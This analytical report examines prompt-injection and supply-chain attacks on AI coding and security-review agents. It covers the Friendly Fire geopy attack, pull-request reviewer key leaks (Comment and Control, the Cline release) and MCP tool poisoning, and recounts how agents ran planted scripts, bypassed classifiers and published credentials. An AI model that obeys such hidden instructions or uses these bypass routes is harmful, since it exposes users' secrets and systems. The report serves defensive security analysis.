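The text was the kind of advice that many projects give human contributors, and an agent that ignored a project's own checks would usually test it poorly. The text did not give the agent orders or try to cancel its instructions, so a filter that looks for commands addressed to a model would find little in it. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy contained any prompt injection, both models said no.

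Claude Code's folder-trust warning did not help either. It asks users to confirm that they trust a folder before the folder's configuration files take effect. Earlier attacks had used these files, which the harness acts on automatically, and Anthropic had issued three patches against such attacks in six months. This attack works without the confirmation because it uses a documentation file, which the harness does not act on automatically. The warning would be awkward in a security review anyway, because the user is opening the folder to find out whether to trust it.

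In some runs, the newer models detected a problem but still ran the program. Sonnet 5 identified that the added files were not part of the official geopy, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match its supposed source code. A human reviewer would probably treat an unexplained program as a finding and stop there. In an agent, the observation is only more text in the prompt, and it prevents nothing unless the model acts on it or the harness has a rule for it.

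The second model, which was supposed to block dangerous commands, also allowed this one. The institute does not analyse why, but the design of Claude Code's classifier suggests an explanation. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not file contents or the agent's explanations. This prevents text in a hostile file or the agent's explanations from swaying its decision. But in this case it would have received a request for security testing followed by a command to run a security script, and the command would have appeared to match the request.

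The classifier's default rules included an instruction to block code from external repositories. However, the classifier also trusts the project the user is working in, and Anthropic's current documentation still describes the working directory as trusted. That makes sense for a developer's own project, but a stranger's library gets the same trust when an analyst opens it in that directory.

### The evidence

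The researchers say they repeated the attack successfully numerous times, but they do not give the number of attempts or a success rate, and they warn that results may vary between runs. One success proves the attack is possible, but without a rate nobody can tell whether one agent resisted better than another, or whether a later version is an improvement. A low success rate could be enough for an attacker, since many agents may review the same popular library.

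The transfer between models is stronger evidence than the repetitions. The researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it then worked on the other three models without changes, so the attack is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one model. However, four models from two companies are a small sample to support the institute's belief that no model update can solve the problem. Both companies have since released newer models.

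The researchers stopped the demonstration once the hidden program had started, and did not try to gain further privileges, reach other machines or leave a sandbox. On an ordinary laptop, though, an attacker may not need to go further, because the program already has the analyst's permissions. The copy the researchers published contains a harmless program, and The Hacker News (2026) knew of no real attacks using the method.

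Nothing in geopy's own code called the hidden program, so a developer who installed this altered version without any review would not have run it. The most troubling part of the result is that the review itself caused the harm. This does not show that skipping reviews is safer, because an attacker who controls a library can also put malicious code where every user will run it. A comparison with human reviewers would have been useful, since some of them might also have run a script that the documentation recommended.

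### The case against agents in defence

In the technical paper, the AI Now Institute advises organisations with safety-critical operations against letting any agent read untrusted material if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, including the machine it runs on. The same advice covers agents whose output informs security decisions or feeds an automated process that does not clean its input. The accompanying policy summary is broader, and advises organisations against using such agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

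The advice about running code follows from the demonstration. An agent that reads a stranger's files and can run programs may run the stranger's program, and the second model cannot reliably stop it.

The advice about security decisions goes much further, and would rule out even an agent that can only read files if anyone acts on its report. A security report that nobody acts on has little use. Friendly Fire provides no evidence about such agents, but Pandey and Bhujang's log experiment does, because their model had no tools and still produced false reports. Even so, a team can check important conclusions against other evidence instead of giving up the agent.

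Milanov and Khlaaf also doubt that a sandbox is enough. A program that is already running can probe the sandbox for flaws, and researchers found two in Claude Code's own sandbox in 2026. This is a good reason not to rely on a single barrier, but a weaker reason to dismiss sandboxes, because the attacker then needs a second flaw that works on that particular machine.

### Approval fatigue

The institute objects to having a person approve every command because somebody would have to sit beside the agent all day, which defeats the purpose of automation. It also cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, and on how attention declines when people repeat the same interaction many times. Companies that make coding agents call the second problem approval fatigue or prompt fatigue. Staff without security training might not recognise a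 suspicious command even if they were paying attention.

The best evidence for this objection comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), though Anthropic draws a different conclusion. It reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when the question seems worth their time.

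Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

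The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people may be more careful with their own machines. The artificial setting explains the decline over a session less well. The classifier's 89% figure applies to commands whose text was clearly dangerous. The command in Friendly Fire looked like routine testing, and auto mode approved it.

OpenAI makes a similar case for auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the company's own use in which Codex took 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing model handled the other 720, which would otherwise have interrupted a person, and refused 7. In tests with artificial prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data, the reviewer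 refused 99.3%. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled it in some cases, and they do not expect such a system to provide guarantees.

Both vendors therefore agree with the institute that people are poor at approving long series of commands. They disagree about whether a model is a good enough replacement. A team that wants human approval to be effective should probably ask for it rarely, and only for decisions the person can judge, such as whether an unfamiliar program should run.

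### Codex's default restrictions

Vaughan (2026) argued in *The Friendly Fire Exploit* that Codex's default settings already block most of the attack, partly because Codex would show the developer the script before running it. But according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the recommended settings let Codex run commands without asking inside version-controlled folders, where most software projects are kept.

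Auto-review would not necessarily check the script either. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewing model checks only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, such as to use the network or edit files elsewhere on the machine. A script that stays inside the boundary runs without review.

Vaughan's claims about the sandbox itself are better supported. By default, commands that Codex runs have no network access and can write only to the project folder and some temporary folders. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even when the model misjudges a program. Without network access, a hidden program cannot send passwords to the attacker or download further tools.

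The result for Codex is hard to interpret because the institute reports that the program ran on the host system but does not say whether it ran inside Codex's sandbox or whether the reviewing model had approved a request to leave it. The Hacker News writes that the tested setup had no sandbox in the way. The sandbox may also not work when Codex runs in a container (an isolated environment that shares the host's operating system), and the researchers say they used a Linux system or a container. If the program ran inside a working sandbox, it could have done far less damage than "remote code execution" suggests, but the failure was more serious if the reviewing model let it out.

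Even a well-contained program can interfere with the review. Its output goes back to the agent and can include a false report that no problems were found. The program may also be able to change project files before the agent reads them.

Both products also have stricter settings. In read-only mode, Codex can read files but needs approval to run commands. Claude Code has a mode that blocks every action that would normally need permission, unless the user has approved that kind of action in advance. With these settings, a team can follow the institute's advice about running code and still use an agent to read a library.

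However, a read-only agent cannot confirm a flaw by triggering it, so its review would produce more suspected flaws and fewer confirmed ones.

Vaughan also suggests telling the agent not to run anything from the library. Anthropic's classifier treats such a request as a reason to block a command, but the request can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs certainty, and Vaughan gives an example that blocks scripts from the project under review. Such a rule should also cover compiled programs, because in some of the institute's runs the agent skipped the script and started the hidden program directly.

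### Disposable machines

A team that wants its agent to run a stranger's code can run the agent on a machine that contains nothing valuable and delete the machine afterwards. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) considers some form of sandbox the only safe choice where an attack is possible. He endorsed the security researcher Johann Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, restrict their outgoing connections, monitor them, and deny them access to home folders and credentials.

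Rehberger had just shown another way to hijack Claude Code in auto mode. The classifier allowed the malicious process to start. Claude then detected the problem and tried to stop the process, but the classifier blocked that command. A safety check that judges commands one at a time can block a repair. If the agent runs on a disposable machine, the user can delete the machine instead.

Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but demanding, because each new capability must be configured separately and many tasks require access to the network or the host. An agent that uses a hosted model also needs at least one secret, its credential for the provider. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own restrictions inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including that credential. OpenAI recommends this arrangement only for trusted projects,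 which excludes the library in Friendly Fire.

Codex's cloud version avoids some of these problems. It runs in containers that OpenAI manages and has no access to the user's computer. It removes the secrets the user configured for the environment before the agent starts, and the agent has no internet access unless the user enables it. Sending code to OpenAI's servers may be unacceptable for a confidential program, but it carries little risk when the code is a public library.

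The institute's warning about sandbox flaws also applies to disposable machines. The risk depends on what an attacker can reach after breaking out. Escaping a virtual machine on the analyst's laptop gives the attacker the analyst's files, which is much more than they would get by escaping a container on a separate server with no stored credentials.

### Changes since July

The Hacker News described the danger as limited partly because users had to switch on the self-approving modes themselves. That is no longer true of Claude Code. When auto mode launched in March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called asking for approval "a safe default". On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. According to the current documentation, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless the user or an administrator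 has chosen otherwise. An analyst who installs Claude Code today and asks it to check a library will therefore normally be using the kind of mode that the institute attacked.

The documentation also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Anthropic has improved the classifier, partly with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation that designed attacks against it. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

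Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test the agents with 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review. With these safety checks off, the attack success rate averaged 0.09% for the latest Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

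That is a strong result, and it is evidence that some models are harder to hijack than others. But Sonnet 5 also ran the hidden program in Friendly Fire, on a version of Claude Code only slightly older than the one Trajectory Labs tested in mid-July. Anthropic may have improved something between the tests, but the simpler explanation is that they measured different things. Trajectory Labs counted successes such as data theft, fraud and phishing, and used attacks optimised against another model, Opus 4.7. In Friendly Fire, the agent only had to run a plausible script. Teams that review strangers' code would learn more from a test built around that task.

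Anthropic notes that OpenAI has also released a new version of Codex's auto-review since the test, which could alter the result. Vaughan (2026) reports that an August update, version 0.146.1, makes Codex, when running its most cyber-capable models, refuse high-risk operations unless the user's policy explicitly permits them. Vaughan was wrong about the approval settings, so this claim is worth checking against OpenAI's documentation. The update might also make little difference to Friendly Fire, since running a testing script inside the sandbox may not count as high-risk.

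Friendly Fire falls outside both companies' security disclosure policies, but Milanov and Khlaaf informed them anyway and offered to help them reproduce it. Neither company answered ITPro's request for comment for *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*. Anthropic's reply to Rehberger's later report gives an idea of its position. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the company said the product was working as designed, and Rehberger summarised the rest of its answer as saying that auto mode is a convenience feature and "not a security guarantee".

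This resembles the Binutils developers' decision not to promise protection against hostile files. That position is defensible for a tool that developers mostly use on their own code, but less so when the same tool is advertised for checking other people's code. The institute's paper names only the versions it tested, and newer ones are not necessarily safe.

### The cost of going without

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI accepts that agents cannot reliably separate text from instructions, but disagrees that this makes them unfit for defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames designs in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to protect it. He recommends separating these powers. The evidence supports his view better than it supports a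 general ban, because Friendly Fire needed an agent that could both read untrusted data and run commands to start the program, and would need access to sensitive systems to do serious harm.

Governments and companies are asking for more AI in defence. Schneier's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) reports that the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, recommend using AI to find vulnerabilities earlier, monitor unusual behaviour and respond faster. Schneier adds that this means AI in general, not necessarily chatbots. In August, more than 100 technology, security and financial companies called for giving operators of critical infrastructure wider access to defensive models, according to IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026). Some of those companies presumably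 sell such products. Still, the flaws agents found in Firefox and PHP were real, and an organisation that gives up agents would find such flaws more slowly or leave them for an attacker.

The institute's argument depends partly on its view that AI's offensive abilities are unproven, so it sees little to justify the risks of using AI in defence. That view soon looked outdated. The day after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents began the activity that led them into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face then used its own agents to investigate the intrusion, which the institute's advice would have ruled out.

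## Pull-request reviewers and the warning that they were not hardened

In Friendly Fire, an analyst had to open a library and ask for a review, but many software projects have an agent that starts automatically whenever someone, possibly a stranger, proposes a change. Anthropic released such a reviewer, Claude Code Security Review, in August 2025. Its documentation now warns that the tool can't handle hostile input, so users have to keep that input away from it.

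### A reviewer beside the keys

On GitHub, where many projects keep their code, anyone can make their own copy, or fork, of a public project, edit that copy and propose the changes in a pull request. GitHub also offers a build service, GitHub Actions, which Microsoft describes in a June 2026 analysis. A project stores a workflow, a file that lists jobs and the events that start them. When one of those events occurs, GitHub runs the jobs on a temporary virtual machine called the runner, which may hold cloud credentials, keys for outside services and tokens for publishing releases.

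Most of these jobs follow fixed steps, such as compiling and testing the code. An AI reviewer instead reads the change with its title and description, decides which tools to use, and posts comments. It needs at least two secrets: a key for the model provider and a GitHub token for posting.

In its announcement of 6 August 2025, Anthropic promised a process in which "no code reaches production without a baseline security review". It said the reviewer had caught a flaw in a system that managed Anthropic's internal credentials. The announcement did not mention prompt injection.

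### The wording and its date

In *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, the instructions that accompany the code, Anthropic warns that the action (GitHub's word for a reusable workflow component) "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and limits its use to "trusted PRs" (pull requests). Anthropic also recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve each workflow run for an outside contributor.

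This text was probably written after the launch. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), the security researcher Aonan Guan reported an attack on the reviewer in October 2025, and Anthropic updated the security section of its documentation in November. An earlier version of the section may have had a weaker warning, but for at least part of the tool's first three months, users may not have had the explicit exclusion that people now quote.

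### Comment and Control

Guan published the attack on 15 April in *Comment And Control* (2026). The reviewer copied each pull request's title straight into its prompt, placed no limits on the agent's tools, and let every command the agent ran inherit the runner's credentials. Guan used a pull-request title to tell the agent to run a harmless command and return the output as a security finding, and the agent did. When Anthropic asked whether the same method could expose something more sensitive, Guan got the agent to publish Anthropic's API key and a GitHub token in its review comment.

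Guan tried the idea on two other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. One was Google's Gemini CLI Action, which answers issues, the reports and requests that users file on a project's page. When the researchers added comments that imitated a trusted part of the prompt, the agent publicly posted its own API key.

GitHub's Copilot Agent had more protection. GitHub removed credentials from the agent's command shell, scanned outgoing changes for secrets and restricted network connections. The researchers hid instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub does not display, so a maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot would see only an ordinary request. Copilot then published four credentials in a pull request. Credentials had been removed from the shell but not from neighbouring processes, the scan did not recognise them, and the network filter had to allow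 traffic to GitHub, where the attacker would collect them.

Guan and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describe modest responses from the vendors. Severity ratings run from 0 to 10.

| Agent | Vendor's severity rating | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | 9.4, critical | $100 | Blocked one command and updated the documentation |
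| Gemini CLI Action | None reported | $1,337 | Added cautions to the agent's standing instructions |
| Copilot Agent | None reported | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

None of these responses removed the combination that made the attack possible. Guan points out that other commands reveal the same information as the one Anthropic blocked, although he did not attempt a full attack on the repaired version. Google left the Gemini agent's tools unchanged. Guan recommends allowing only the few tools an agent needs, which is sounder than blocking dangerous commands one at a time.

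None of the three companies had published an advisory or a CVE entry when Guan went public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned a vulnerable version. Pinning, a common precaution against tampered updates, makes a workflow fetch the same version every time, so these users wouldn't get the fix automatically and most needed an advisory. Anthropic's sample workflow fetches the latest version of the reviewer each time, so people who copied it should have received the fix without doing anything.

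### Strangers' pull requests

The attack is harder to carry out on the sample workflow than these results suggest. As Guan acknowledges, GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets from workflows run on pull requests from forks. This rule applies to the ordinary trigger, which Anthropic's sample uses, and the reviewer cannot run without one of those secrets, its API key. A stranger's pull request should therefore not produce a review or leak any secrets.

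The danger comes from people who can already create branches in the project, and from workflows that use a different trigger that supplies secrets even for forks. VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that most AI agent integrations need that trigger. It gives no figures, so the number of exposed projects is unknown.

GitHub's default also conflicts with the promise to review all code, because a project that keeps the default gets automatic reviews of changes by people it already trusts but not of changes by strangers. A maintainer who notices this gap may close it by switching triggers, which would create the conditions for the attack. The sample workflow has no comment warning against this.

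### A check that let any bot through

Anthropic also offers Claude Code Action, a more general action that answers questions, labels issues and writes code. By default it can read and change a project's code, issues and workflow files. For this action, Anthropic enforced the exclusion in software, so only people with permission to change the project could start the agent.

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 1 June 2026) describes a flaw in that check. The action accepted any account whose name marked it as a bot, on the assumption that the project's administrators had installed it. But anyone can register a bot on GitHub and use it to open an issue on any public project, even if the project's owner hasn't installed it. Only one of the action's two modes also checked that the user was human.

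RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, used such a bot to submit an issue that looked like an error message. Claude tried to recover from the supposed error by running the commands in the issue, and it copied the runner's credentials to a place where the attacker could read them. An attacker could exchange those credentials for a token with write access to the project. Claude Code Action's own repository used a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that fetched it. RyotaK demonstrated the attack only in test repositories, and The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had used it against a real target.

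A November 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Security* (2025) wrongly stated that bots "cannot trigger this action" by default. A careful maintainer who relied on that page could still have been exposed.

RyotaK reported the vulnerability on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. Further fixes took until the spring, and version 1.0.94 contains them all. Anthropic rated the severity of the problems 7.8 and paid $4,800 in total.

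Some of those repairs concerned a setting that lets anyone start the agent. Anthropic's documentation described it as "a significant security risk" and recommended it only for workflows with very few permissions, such as ones that only label issues. But Anthropic used the setting in one of its own repositories and in the official example for sorting issues, which many projects copied. RyotaK argued that even the recommended use was unsafe, because the agent still held an API key and could leak secrets in the public summary it posted of its work. Permission to label issues also includes permission to edit them. An attacker who stole that permission could rewrite a trusted person's issue after the issue had started the agent but before the agent read it.

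Anthropic turned off the summaries by default, made the action ignore text edited after it started, and removed credentials from the commands the agent runs. Microsoft then found that this last protection covered the command shell but not the agent's file-reading tool, which could still reach the API key. Microsoft reported this on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May. Removing a reviewer's shell access is good advice, but a reviewer that can only read files and post comments may still publish a key.

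### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), its developers added a workflow on 21 December 2025 that used Claude Code Action to sort incoming issues. They configured the workflow to let anyone start Claude, and gave Claude a command shell.

The workflow's limited GitHub permissions let it read the code and edit issues, much like the example Anthropic's documentation allowed. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. Someone who controlled the issue-sorting agent could replace files in the cache, wait for the nightly release to load them, and steal the publishing credentials. A maintainer who checked only the listed permissions would have missed this route.

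The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January, and says in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that he tried several more times to reach the company. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every token.

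On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change besides the version number was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. The release stayed up for about eight hours and reached roughly 4,000 systems, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*.

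The hostile release is certain, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Press accounts often present prompt injection as the proven cause. It is the likely one, because Khan had seen odd failures in the nightly release workflow between 31 January and 3 February that suggest someone had tampered with the cache, and thought the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that the official advisory rated the incident as low severity, although the same access could have put malicious code on millions of developers' machines.

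Cline concluded that giving a model a shell while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It stopped using AI to sort issues and said that any later automation would be read-only, with no shell. It also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular workflow run.

Agents sometimes resist such attempts. Later in February, an automated attacker called HackerBot-Claw altered a configuration file to mislead a Claude-based reviewer, but Claude detected the attempt and refused, according to The Hacker News. Projects cannot rely on this, because Claude ran the planted command every time in Khan's tests on a copy of Cline's repository.

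### What the exclusion achieves

According to VentureBeat's summary of Anthropic's position, the reviewer was designed for trusted input from a project's own developers, and users who let it read outsiders' pull requests accept additional risk and are responsible for restricting the agent's permissions. This is reasonable for a company whose employees write every change in a private repository. Outsiders cannot open a pull request there, and an employee who wants the keys may have easier ways to get them. Such a company also benefits from a frank statement of the reviewer's limits, and it can still use the reviewer to catch employees' mistakes, as Anthropic did.

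The exclusion is a less convincing answer to Guan's report. Anthropic rated the attack critical, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the user simply went outside the tool's intended purpose. The low bounty fits that view better, although VentureBeat says it was low because Anthropic's bounty programme treats flaws in agent tools separately from flaws in model safety.

The warning about prompt injection also helps only people who see it. Someone who installs the reviewer from its code page probably will, but Anthropic's help page, *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code*, does not repeat it. That page advises setting up the action for every repository that contains production code, and says that automated reviews should complement manual ones. A developer who joins the project later may see only the workflow file.

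Anthropic's own conduct is good evidence that documentation is a weak control. Anthropic warned against letting anyone start Claude Code Action, but its own repository and official example used that setting. A comment in the example explained why. Most people who file issues on a public project lack write access, so maintainers could not follow the warning and still use the Action to sort those issues.

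Other vendors had similar problems. In August 2026, the security firm Novee presented attacks on the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It had tested the agents in the vendors' own repositories with default settings. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that a single issue from an outsider could be enough to steal credentials. Google rated its flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed what its agent trusts when it runs unattended. OpenAI separated the stages of its workflow and documented that the file Novee had exploited is untrusted input. Anthropic issued several patches and, this time, a CVE entry.

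Enforcing an exclusion in software has a clear advantage over only documenting it, because software can be fixed. Anthropic could repair the faulty bot check in Claude Code Action for everyone who updated, but no update will correct the mistake of a maintainer who overlooks a sentence in the documentation. The Binutils developers also excluded hostile files by policy, but a disassembler is easy to run in a sandbox. A pull-request reviewer is harder to isolate because it needs a key and a way to post comments.

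### Trusted changes in an open project

Open-source projects exist partly to accept changes from strangers. If the reviewer runs only on trusted pull requests, it won't check the changes most likely to be malicious.

Anthropic recommends a setting that requires a maintainer to look at a stranger's pull request and approve it before the workflow runs. This would probably stop a title as blatant as Guan's, provided the maintainer reads it. It would be less effective against text that GitHub hides from view or a plausible note deep in a long change. To approve the run safely, the maintainer has to inspect the change for hostile content before running the tool that is supposed to inspect it. Volunteers who are already short of time are also likely to tire of these requests and approve them with less care.

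Approval also has to cover exactly what the agent later reads. In *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, Jha reports that a collaborator who could sort issues but not start Claude could add text to a run that a maintainer had already authorised. The report gives the flaw a severity of 7.5.

Even a trusted colleague's pull request can contain text written by a stranger. A developer who copies an outside library into the project also brings in its documentation, and the attack in Friendly Fire required little more than that. The risk depends on where the text came from, and the name on the pull request is only a rough guide to its origin.

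Microsoft recommends that an AI workflow never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. This rule does not depend on judging contributors. A standard pull-request reviewer on an open project has all three. The maintainers could run it without secrets on the runner by having a separate service hold the model key and post the comments, but they would have to build or find that service. A simpler measure is to make the secrets less useful to an attacker. Microsoft advises a separate key for each workflow, with the fewest possible permissions, and alerts for unusual use. If the reviewer's key has a low spending limit and its GitHub token can only post comments, a successful injection wastes some money and produces a misleading review. The maintainers still have to keep the reviewer away from any cache that their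 release workflow uses.

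## Tampered scanners, plug-ins, models and sandboxes

Keeping hostile text away from an agent does not protect it if someone has altered the tools it runs. An agent that checks a project for known flaws may run an ordinary scanner and interpret the results, in which case it depends on everyone who can publish a new version of that scanner.

### The Trivy compromise

Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security, searches software for known vulnerabilities. Projects on GitHub can automatically install it with the setup-trivy action and run it with trivy-action. On 19 March 2026, an attacker altered the scanner and both actions to steal credentials.

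According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attack began in late February, when someone exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub workflows and took a privileged access token. Trivy's developers disclosed this on 1 March and replaced their credentials over a few days, but did not revoke all the old ones at once. GitHub's security advisory on the attack, *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), explains that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials. Cline had made a similar mistake a month earlier, when it deleted the wrong token.

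On 19 March, the attacker published a malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4, and redirected 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags and all seven of setup-trivy's to malicious commits. A tag is a label, such as 0.34.0, that points to a particular commit, and someone with enough access can move it. Workflows that had used the same version for years therefore began fetching malicious code, although nobody had edited them. The attacker also copied the author names, dates and messages of the original commits to make the replacements look old.

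The malicious scanner was available for about three hours, setup-trivy for about four and trivy-action for about twelve. According to Aqua Security's timeline, its team contained the attack at 20:38 UTC that evening, but by the advisory's figures trivy-action stayed malicious until about 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attacker used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a public store of container images, where they stayed up for about ten hours. The attacker also made some of Aqua Security's internal repositories public.

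The added code collected cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other machines, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent them to a web address that closely resembled Aqua Security's own. It also stole tokens for publishing npm packages, which attackers soon used to spread malware through the npm registry. Aqua Security found no sign that its commercial products were affected.

In trivy-action, the theft happened before the normal scan, so users still got the results they expected. Comparing Trivy's report with another scanner's would not have exposed the attack, nor would an agent's careful reading of the output. An attacker with this much control could presumably also have deleted findings from the report, but Aqua Security describes only theft.

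The cloud security company Aviatrix reports an earlier tampering in which two versions of Trivy's VS Code extension, uploaded on 27 and 28 February, contained hidden prompts meant to make developers' AI coding tools collect data. The prompts were not in the public source code, so developers who reviewed it before installing the extension would not have found them.

### Pins, signatures and clean rebuilds

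Aqua Security advises users to pin actions to a full commit hash. The hash is computed from the commit itself, so an attacker cannot point it at different code. Pinning protected most users who had done it. But trivy-action commits from before 9 April 2025 fetched setup-trivy by its tag, so users who had pinned to one of them got a safe copy of trivy-action that then downloaded the malicious setup-trivy. A pin protects only the component it names, so a team also has to check what that component downloads.

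One trivy-action tag, 0.35.0, was not compromised. The advisory credits GitHub's immutable releases feature, which is meant to prevent changes after publication. Aqua Security also gives that explanation, but elsewhere writes that the tag already pointed to the commit the attacker used as a base, and that the feature's badge doesn't guarantee that nobody has moved a tag. GitHub showed the same badge beside the malicious tags, possibly because the attacker had locked them after changing them, since the feature preserves malicious releases as well as legitimate ones.

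Signatures have a similar limit. A signature can show that a file came from a project's release process, but the attacker used Trivy's own process to build version 0.69.4, and the advisory's list of malicious images includes a signature for it. The advisory therefore also includes a check of the signing date, since a version signed on 1 March, for example, predates the attack of 19 March. This check is a good way to find a safe version afterwards, but it could not have warned anyone on the evening of the attack.

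Waiting before updating would have worked better against version 0.69.4. Aqua Security's commercial product lags behind the open-source scanner and takes in new code only after a security review, so it never included the malicious release. A blue team could likewise wait a few days before installing new versions of its tools. The delay would not have protected workflows that used the old tags, and it postpones urgent fixes.

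Separate credentials limit the damage when these checks fail. On GitHub's own runners, the malware searched the memory of the program that runs the job, so a secret was at risk even if the workflow had never passed it to Trivy. The scanner therefore needs its own job, without cloud credentials or publishing tokens. A compromised scanner can still leak the source code, because it has to read the code to scan it.

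On developers' computers, the malicious scanner also installed a second program that kept running after the scan and could download more code, so removing Trivy was not enough. Rebuilding the computer from a known clean state is safer than searching for everything an attacker might have left, but the team still has to revoke stolen credentials separately. According to the advisory, malicious copies may also remain in caches, so a careless rebuild could install the same version again.

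### Misleading plug-in descriptions

Many agents reach their tools through MCP plug-ins, which are usually called servers even when they run on the analyst's own laptop. According to *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), the protocol requires each server to supply its tools' names, descriptions in ordinary language and input specifications. The harness gives these to the model so that it can choose a tool and call it correctly. The plug-in's author can therefore write text that the model reads before it has read any evidence.

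On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification*, which showed how to abuse plug-in descriptions through a method the company called tool poisoning. A description can contain instructions unrelated to the tool, and a model that follows them may disclose private data or take actions its user never requested. For example, the description of a plug-in that looks up suspicious addresses could include an instruction to attach a private file to every query. Invariant Labs listed Anthropic, OpenAI and the code editor Cursor among those affected.

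Telling a model to ignore instructions in tool descriptions is no remedy, because legitimate descriptions consist largely of instructions for using the tool.

Willison also noted that a server can change its description after the user has approved it, so a tool that looked safe on the first day may be sending access keys to an attacker a week later. He added that if the agent uses several servers, a malicious one can interfere with calls to a trusted one. A team that installs an untrusted plug-in beside its disassembler can therefore get false results even if the disassembler and its own plug-in are sound.

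A harness can save a tool's approved description and ask for approval again whenever it changes, but this depends on the user seeing the whole text. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) documents three independent server implementations in which the description a person sees when approving a tool differs from the one the model reads. The harness should show the person exactly what it will send to the model, or reject any description it cannot display in full.

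An accurate description does not guarantee that a plug-in is safe either. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports on plug-ins that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and started malware on Windows before the agent's first tool call. Starting the plug-in was enough to run the malware, so the model's resistance to injection made no difference.

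Plug-in marketplaces and registries offer little protection. The security company OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 servers, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some used expired domain names, which a stranger could register to take over the address. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* counted 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry, of which 3,007 (16%) ran remotely and offered neither a package nor a link to source code. Users can't inspect the code on these servers or pin a version of it, and the operators can change it at any time.

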